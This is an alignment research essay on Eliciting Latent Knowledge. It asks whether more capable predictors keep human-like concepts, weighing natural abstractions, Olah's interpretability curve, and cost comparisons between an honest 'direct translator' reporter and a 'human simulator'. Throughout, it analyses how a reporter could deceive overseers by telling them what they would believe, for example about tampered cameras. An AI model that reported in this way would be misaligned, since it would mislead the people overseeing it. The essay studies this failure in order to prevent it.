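The distinction came up in a dispute about evolution. The post *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that genes cannot directly make people afraid of death. A person learns the concept of death from the world, and nothing in the genome specifies which brain cells will represent it. Anyone trying to find the concept of a tree inside a trained neural network has the same problem. The post concludes that at least one of three things must be true: evolution solved this problem in a way that AI developers could copy, evolution solved it in a way they cannot copy, or genes cannot refer to most learned concepts. It argues for the last of these.

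A commenter replied that genes could pick out a concept by example. The genome could encode something like ten pictures of trees, and the developed brain could search for the neuron that responded to them most strongly. The genome would not need to specify where the neuron was or exactly which objects count as trees. The simplest proposal for ELK works the same way. The commenter thinks this approach works in people and probably in many current networks. In the commenter's view, most of the difficulty of ELK is keeping it working up to superintelligence, whose ontology might be arbitrarily strange. An appeal to natural abstractions at that point is "an orthogonal argument" to the one about brains.

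The comment does not develop this remark, so the general argument given here is a reconstruction. Suppose researchers find that a predictor has a simple variable for the diamond. A predictor a thousand times larger might keep that variable, spread the information over several unfamiliar ones, or do without it. Measuring the difficulty at one size does not show how it changes with size. So even if every system now in use shares our concepts, that does not show that honest reporting will stay easy. Measurements at several sizes would show a trend, but it might not continue outside the range measured. For example, the similarity between vision networks and monkey brains rose for years before it fell.

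Honest reporting could get harder as predictors become more capable, even if they all stored the diamond's position in the same three variables. The search would find subtler plans, and people would label more of them wrongly. A predictor that understood people better would also have a clearer variable for what they would believe, which would make a human simulator easier to build.

But the questions are not completely independent, because the reason people and today's networks share concepts affects whether we should expect more capable systems to share them too. The world may allow only a few good summaries, in which case more capable learners should keep finding them, as Wentworth and the Platonic hypothesis both predict. Or the concepts may match because people and today's networks have similarly limited memory and computation. A system with fewer limits would then have less need for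 our concepts. The commenter on the genome post takes this view of many human abstractions.

We may not be able to tell from today's networks whether the world's structure or shared limits explain the match with human concepts. Suppose someone thinks the two explanations are equally likely, and both give a 90% chance of finding human concepts in a current network. Finding them should leave her at 50%. Suppose researchers then train a network with far more memory than its task requires, so that it has little need to summarise. The chance of finding human concepts in it might still be 90% if the world's structure explains the match, but only 20% if shared limits do. Finding them should raise her confidence in the world's structure from 50% to about 82%. A match at one level of capability can therefore be evidence about how the difficulty changes with capability, but only if researchers test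 what produces the match.

### What counts as a difficult translation

The difficulty of translation also depends on what it means for the predictor to know something. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, worried that if a correct translation can be arbitrarily complex, no practical method will find it. He described three levels of difficulty, each with its own standard for knowledge.

| Level | What the predictor counts as knowing | Example | Problem for the reporter |
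|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Anything that can be inferred from its internal state | If it represents how some dominoes are arranged, it "knows" how they will fall | The reporter may have to work out far more than the predictor ever did |
| 2 | Anything that a short, fast program could extract from its internal state | It knows a sorting method if it has a readable book about it, but not if the book is encrypted | The right program may be cheap to run but hard to find |
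| 1 | Anything that it also knows it knows | Someone who thinks water is made of tiny demons may predict its behaviour perfectly without knowing that it is H₂O | Nobody has defined this precisely |

Demski hoped level 1 would also limit how hard the translation is to find. He suggests that a system has to know it could have told the truth in order to deceive someone. A method that elicited only this kind of knowledge might therefore prevent deception without solving the harder versions of ELK.

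He made level 2 more precise by giving each program a score of *K* + log *T*, where *K* is its length and *T* is the time it takes to run. With base-2 logarithms, a program of length 6 that takes 8 steps scores 6 + 3 = 9. The predictor has "*L*-knowledge" of a fact if some program with a score below *L* can work out the fact from a record of the predictor's computation. The program may output "can't tell", but any other answer it gives must be right. Without this rule, a program that always printed "yes" would be enough to credit the predictor with knowledge whenever the answer happened to be yes.

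The encrypted book shows why a low score may not be enough. Suppose the key is 128 bits long. A program that contains the key is 128 bits longer than one that reads a plain copy, while a program that tries every key can take 2¹²⁸ times as long. Either way, the score rises by about 128, the same as if 16 characters were added to a program. But trying every key would take too long to be practical, and nobody could write the program that contains the key without knowing the key. Similarly, a direct translator might have a modest score even though training had no realistic way of finding it.

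A shared concept helps most with this part of the problem. If the predictor already has a variable for the diamond, a reporter that puts slightly more weight on that variable will fit the labels slightly better, so gradient descent can find it in small steps. Gradient descent can't find an encrypted variable this way, because a nearly correct key is no more useful than a completely wrong one.

Christiano replied to Demski that a translator can be arbitrarily complex on its own but not relative to the predictor. In that case, he argued, learning both together might be little harder than learning the predictor alone. His argument relies on ARC's criterion that a predictor knows only what it uses to make better predictions.

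This argument works best for facts that the predictor represents directly. A predictor might represent the diamond's position and the walls of the vault without computing whether the diamond is inside them. Computing that takes only a few comparisons, but other questions could require much longer calculations from what the predictor represents, and people could ask an unlimited number of such questions. Restricting the questions to facts the predictor uses would limit the computation needed, but would exclude whatever happens behind a permanent screen.

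The vault's owner doesn't need to ask everything. For a particular question, people may be able to divide it into smaller ones until each concerns something the predictor already represents. Adding up the work for these steps gives an upper limit on the work needed for an honest answer. The limit may be much higher than the work actually needed, but it doesn't depend on how much work all the other questions would take.

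### A translator that gets relatively cheaper but still loses

Absolute and relative compute requirements matter for different reasons. Suppose that developers build three predictors, each requiring a thousand times as much compute as the last, while the compute required for a human simulator stays the same.

| Cost of predictor | Cost of direct translator | Translator as a share of predictor | Cost of human simulator | Cheaper reporter |
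|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10² | 10% | 10³ | Translator, by a factor of 10 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 1% | 10³ | Simulator, by a factor of 10 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁶ | 0.1% | 10³ | Simulator, by a factor of 1,000 |

The translator needs fewer resources relative to the predictor at each step. For the largest predictor it adds only 0.1%, which a developer would hardly notice, so it meets ARC's demand for a competitive solution. But a training method that favours reporters that use fewer resources compares the translator with the human simulator rather than with the predictor, so it would select the translator for the smallest predictor and the simulator for the other two.

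In these figures, the translator's complexity is the predictor's complexity raised to the power of two thirds. It equals the simulator's complexity when the predictor's is about 32,000. Researchers who tested only the smallest predictor would find an honest reporter, with the translator well below the simulator in complexity. If they then tested larger predictors but measured only the translator's share of the total complexity, the results would seem to improve as the reporter became dishonest.

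Gao has argued that, in the worst case, no method can find the direct translator if it chooses reporters without considering the predictor. The table gives a simple example. The rule "choose the reporter that uses the fewest resources" is the same in every row, but it selects a different kind of reporter once the predictor is large enough.

Correct labels could offset the translator's larger penalty, but the number needed grows quickly with the size of the predictor. Suppose penalties are measured in bits, and each correct label that the simulator contradicts adds 6.6 bits to its penalty, as it would for a reporter that is 99% confident. For the middle predictor, the translator's penalty is 9,000 bits larger than the simulator's, so developers would need about 1,360 of these labels. For the largest predictor, they would need about 151,000. The labels must be for questions that ordinary overseers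 would answer incorrectly, and the definition of high capability implies that such labels are hard to obtain.

If a concept remained shared at every level, the middle columns of the table would change. A reporter that reads three coordinates would need only about 30 more bits each time the predictor became a thousand times larger. The translator would then need 100, 130 and 160 bits instead of 10², 10⁴ and 10⁶. It would not be as large as the simulator until the predictor's size reached 10⁹³, far larger than anyone could build. So the natural abstraction hypothesis could settle how the translator's size grows, provided it holds across the whole range. Evidence that it holds in the top row doesn't rule out the figures in the other two.

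However, the amount of computation the simulator needs is unlikely to stay fixed. If a large predictor already has a variable for what people will believe, a simulator that reads it could need as little computation as the translator.

### Whether a better predictor would stop using human concepts

Gao came to doubt that language models would keep learning human abstractions, partly because a predictor with unlimited computing power would do better by simulating every molecule of air in a room than by using those abstractions. So even if human concepts are ideal at some level of capability, they must eventually stop being ideal, and he expects a system's abstractions to become stranger beyond that point.

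It is still unknown whether there is a range of capability in which systems favour human concepts and, if so, whether that range includes systems powerful enough to be dangerous. Gao thinks it might, but calls the idea "kind of iffy". He supports experiments on the question but warns against reading too much into them, because abstractions might become steadily more natural as models grow, then less natural before the models are powerful enough to matter.

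The commenter on the genome post suggests how this could happen well before the limit. People treat a coin toss as random because they cannot calculate how the coin will land. A system that tracked the coin's spin and the air currents could predict the result better, so it would have a reason to abandon our summary of the toss as random. It might also find regularities that involve too many things for a person to keep in mind at once.

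Wentworth gives a more extreme example in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). He imagines an AI system that models the whole world as quantum fields, the lowest level of description in physics. Its simulation would include people, so it could predict their behavior, but it would not reason with human concepts. Another commenter objected that a system that can talk with people about their concepts must be able to think in them. Wentworth replied that it could simulate the outcome of each sound its loudspeaker might make, then choose the sound that led to its target outcome. He was arguing the other side's case and does not expect real systems to work this way.

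This example is worse for ELK than a simple lack of shared concepts. The system already simulates people, so it can predict a person's answer to a question by simulating someone being asked. To report where the diamond really is, it would need a definition of a diamond in terms of quantum fields. For such a system, the human simulator would therefore be easy to build and the direct translator very hard, whatever the system could say in conversation.

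One reply is that no real predictor could come close to this limit. Describing one molecule of air takes six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. At 32 bits per number, that is 192 bits. Even a memory that stored one bit in every carbon atom would weigh about 80 times as much as the air it described. Any predictor made of ordinary matter therefore has to leave out nearly all the detail of its surroundings, however intelligent it becomes.

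The calculation rules out simulating everything, but it does not determine what a limited predictor would keep. *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* considers a robot that has to catch a ball. The robot needs some way to tell whether it is catching the ball, but it doesn't seem to need to predict every pixel in its camera feed. The title alludes to a natural test of the robot's variables, which is whether simplifying the scene and then predicting gives the same result as predicting in full detail and then simplifying. The ball's position alone fails this test, because two balls in the same place may be moving at different speeds. Position and velocity together come much closer to passing. Other sets of variables could also pass, so the need to simplify does not guarantee that a predictor will simplify as we do.

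A stronger reply from defenders of natural abstractions is that a more capable system might use lower-level concepts when it needed special precision but keep the higher-level ones for everything else. Engineers still use Newton's laws for many purposes, even though their computers could model the same objects in more detail, because the detail would hardly change the answer. The system's new concepts would then add to ours instead of replacing them, as seems to have happened with AlphaZero.

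Whether this reply works depends on how much a finer description improves the prediction. Treating a fair coin toss as random leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If a system can predict 90% of tosses correctly by tracking the spin and the air currents, the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits. But suppose a predictor using the ordinary concept of a diamond is already 99.99% confident that an untouched stone will be in the same place in the next frame. A model of all the stone's atoms could then reduce the uncertainty by at most about 0.0015 bits per frame, so the predictor would gain almost nothing by replacing the concept.

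On this reasoning, concepts of stable physical objects should last longer than concepts of things that people predict badly. A capable predictor might keep its variable for the diamond while using very strange ones for the thief, the guards and the vault's software. That variable would be enough to determine where the diamond is, but it would help less in determining whether someone had tampered with the cameras, because the relevant facts might be among the strange variables. Many small improvements could also add up over a long series of predictions, so the figures for one frame may understate the value of finer detail.

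Nobody can build a predictor that simulates every molecule in a real vault, but a modest network could track every cell in a small Game of Life world, since a 100 by 100 grid has only 10,000 bits of state. Researchers could train networks of increasing size to predict the same worlds, including some large enough to do so without any concept of a glider. At each size, they could measure how complex a reporter must be to recognise gliders, and compare that with the complexity of a reporter that imitates a poorly informed observer. This would show whether the glider concept disappears as soon as a network can predict without it, fades gradually, or remains because the network learned it early and removing it would not improve the predictions.

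### Olah's curve

In 2019, Chris Olah led a team at OpenAI working on interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. He suggested a more detailed path between today's systems and the limit. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) described Olah's views, as he understood them after long discussions, in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*.

Olah drew a curve of how easy models are to interpret as they become more capable. Very simple models are easy to interpret. In a linear regression, for example, the coefficients show how much each input contributes to the result. Somewhat more capable models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. After that, the curve rises again. Olah had found that InceptionV1, an image classifier, was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected concepts to keep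 getting clearer until models reached roughly human performance. Beyond that point, he thought concepts would still be clear-cut but would become increasingly alien, and so harder for people to understand.

The curve could explain why some evidence suggests that concepts become more human with scale, even if Gao is right about the limit. It is also a reason not to extrapolate from the rising part. But it was a hypothesis based on a few comparisons, and it concerns how easily people can understand a model, not whether the model contains a particular human concept.

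On this picture, interpretability would be useful for systems up to and including artificial general intelligence, but perhaps not for much more capable ones. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* adds that even this would be valuable if capability increased gradually, presumably because developers could use well-understood systems to prepare for the next ones. Hubinger also suspects that the final decline appears only because the overseer in the picture is an unaided human. If AI systems helped the overseer, interpretability might level off or even keep rising, because the overseer would be better at understanding the concepts even though they would be just as alien.

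Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts there would be time for this. He compares ELK to scanning mammals' brains as they evolved. Someone doing this might have understood the visual system and the instinct to eat very well, but still been unprepared for human technology, which accumulated through culture rather than genes. Similarly, a reporter might work well until an AI system's capabilities suddenly began to generalise far beyond its training, then fail when people needed it most.

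Christiano replied that ARC aims to update the reporter along with the predictor, rather than train it once and leave it unchanged. After each small step of gradient descent, the method then has to find a good reporter given the good one it had just before. He asked Soares for a concrete example of a computation that would defeat this, and said the cases he could describe did not seem to defeat it. The request is fair, but it does not show that the updates would stay easy. In ARC's own counterexample of a predictor that gradually adopts a second way of predicting the world, one small update requires an entirely new translation.

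If Christiano's approach works, the difficulty depends on how much the predictor's concepts change at each step as well as how alien they eventually become. A large change spread over a million steps might be manageable even if a smaller, sudden one is not. Measuring how well human and AI concepts match before and after training would not distinguish these cases.

### How alien researchers expect the concepts to be

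Researchers who disagree about this rarely give probabilities. The table shows the positions of four who have discussed how concepts change with capability.

| Researcher | Expected concepts in more capable systems | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Most human concepts will have a faithful translation of reasonable length | 10–20% that Yudkowsky is basically right instead |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Some overlap about the natural world, with much less about actions and about the system's own thinking | None for this question |
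| Gao | Human concepts may suit some range of capability, but that range may not include dangerous systems | None |
| Olah, as Hubinger described him in 2019 | Increasingly clear human concepts up to about human level, then clear but alien ones | None |

Wentworth's 10–20% figure comes from *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, which attributes most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Yudkowsky is a founder of AI alignment research and one of its best-known pessimists. The figure is consistent with the probability of at least 85% that Wentworth had earlier given for the hypothesis. If the hypothesis fails badly, he would consider a 99% probability of doom reasonable, and he expects AI systems' ontologies to become more alien as they grow more powerful. So he thinks one fact about the world largely determines both how well AI concepts match ours and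 how that match changes with capability.

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His 2024 comment on Wentworth's post is milder and more specific. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system, because electrons are part of the natural world that it has to predict. He expects less agreement on concepts about possible actions, and much less on concepts that depend on the system's own internals. For example, people call something "easy to understand" partly based on how much effort it takes them. An AI system might have no single notion of effort, and might instead sort problems by which of several methods could solve them.

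On this view, the diamond question is one of the more favourable cases, since the diamond's position is a fact about the natural world. Questions about tampering may be less favourable. An owner who asks whether a plan "tampers" with a camera is thinking of what the camera is for and what counts as normal maintenance. A predictor has to model what will reach the lens, but that may not require dividing up the possible causes in the same way. The owner might do better to ask whether an object is between the lens and the pedestal.

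Another participant in the discussion gave a reason to expect more overlap on concepts about people. Human behaviour depends on what people believe and want, and treating people as having goals is an efficient way to predict them, so any system that predicts people well might represent their goals explicitly. This seems reasonable, but by the same argument the system might equally represent people's mistaken beliefs, which a human simulator would report.

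Yudkowsky suspects that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI system at what its builders intend. He doubts that it can, even if a fairly short translation exists between human intentions and the system's concepts. Wentworth answered that they probably don't disagree much about this, because his hopes mostly don't depend on using training to aim the system. They were discussing a system's goals, not a reporter's answers, but the same gap separates premises 1 and 2 from premise 3. Wentworth, the researcher most closely associated with natural abstractions, is optimistic that a translation exists but much less optimistic that ordinary training would find and use it.

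### If science scales cheaply

Gao describes another way people might manage without a worst-case solution to ELK, one that does not depend on the predictor's concepts. If there is no hard limit on how good people can get at science, and if science takes only moderately more resources than training a predictor, people could scale up research, with help from AI systems, until they understood whatever the predictor knew.

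ARC's breaker had already objected that gradient descent might acquire some knowledge with far less computation than any inquiry people can follow. Gao's alternative relies on this difference staying small. As with translation, it matters how the ratio of the research's computation to the predictor's changes with capability, not just what it is at one level. If research takes ten times as much computation as the predictor at every level, developers could probably still do it for their most important questions. If the ratio rises from ten to a thousand and then to a hundred thousand, research will become impractical even though it was practical at first.

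If the bet succeeds, ELK becomes much less necessary. Gao compares ELK to reward modelling, in which developers train a model to predict how people would judge an AI system's outputs. Suppose a system needs a million judgements that take a minute each. People could make them all in about 16,700 hours, or they could make 50,000 in about 830 hours and train a reward model to supply the rest. The reward model saves a great deal of money, but it only replaces judgements that people could have made themselves. An honest reporter would likewise save people research, but its answers would contain only what they could have discovered themselves.

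Such a saving could still be very important in practice, as Gao acknowledges. The vault's search procedure may consider thousands of plans before the owner has to choose one. A month of research might be feasible for a single plan but too slow to protect the diamond that night. People could use research to check a sample of the reporter's answers and rely on the reporter for the rest.

Easier scientific progress would also affect the competition between reporters. In the invented example, the human simulator always needed 10³ units of resources because the overseers never learned anything new. Suppose they learn enough that simulating them takes 10³, then 10⁵, then 10⁷ units. The direct translator, which needs 10², 10⁴ and 10⁶, would then need a tenth as much as the simulator at every level. A simulator of the earlier, less informed overseers would still need only 10³, but it would disagree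 with the new labels wherever the overseers had learned better. Scientific progress could therefore help even if the predictor's concepts became more alien, as long as the overseers improved quickly enough.

If overseers always kept pace with a predictor, they could check its important answers, so it would never become highly capable as defined here, and Premise 4 would matter much less. Gao is not very optimistic about existing proposals for doing science in this way, though he says he has not thought about them much and could easily change his mind.
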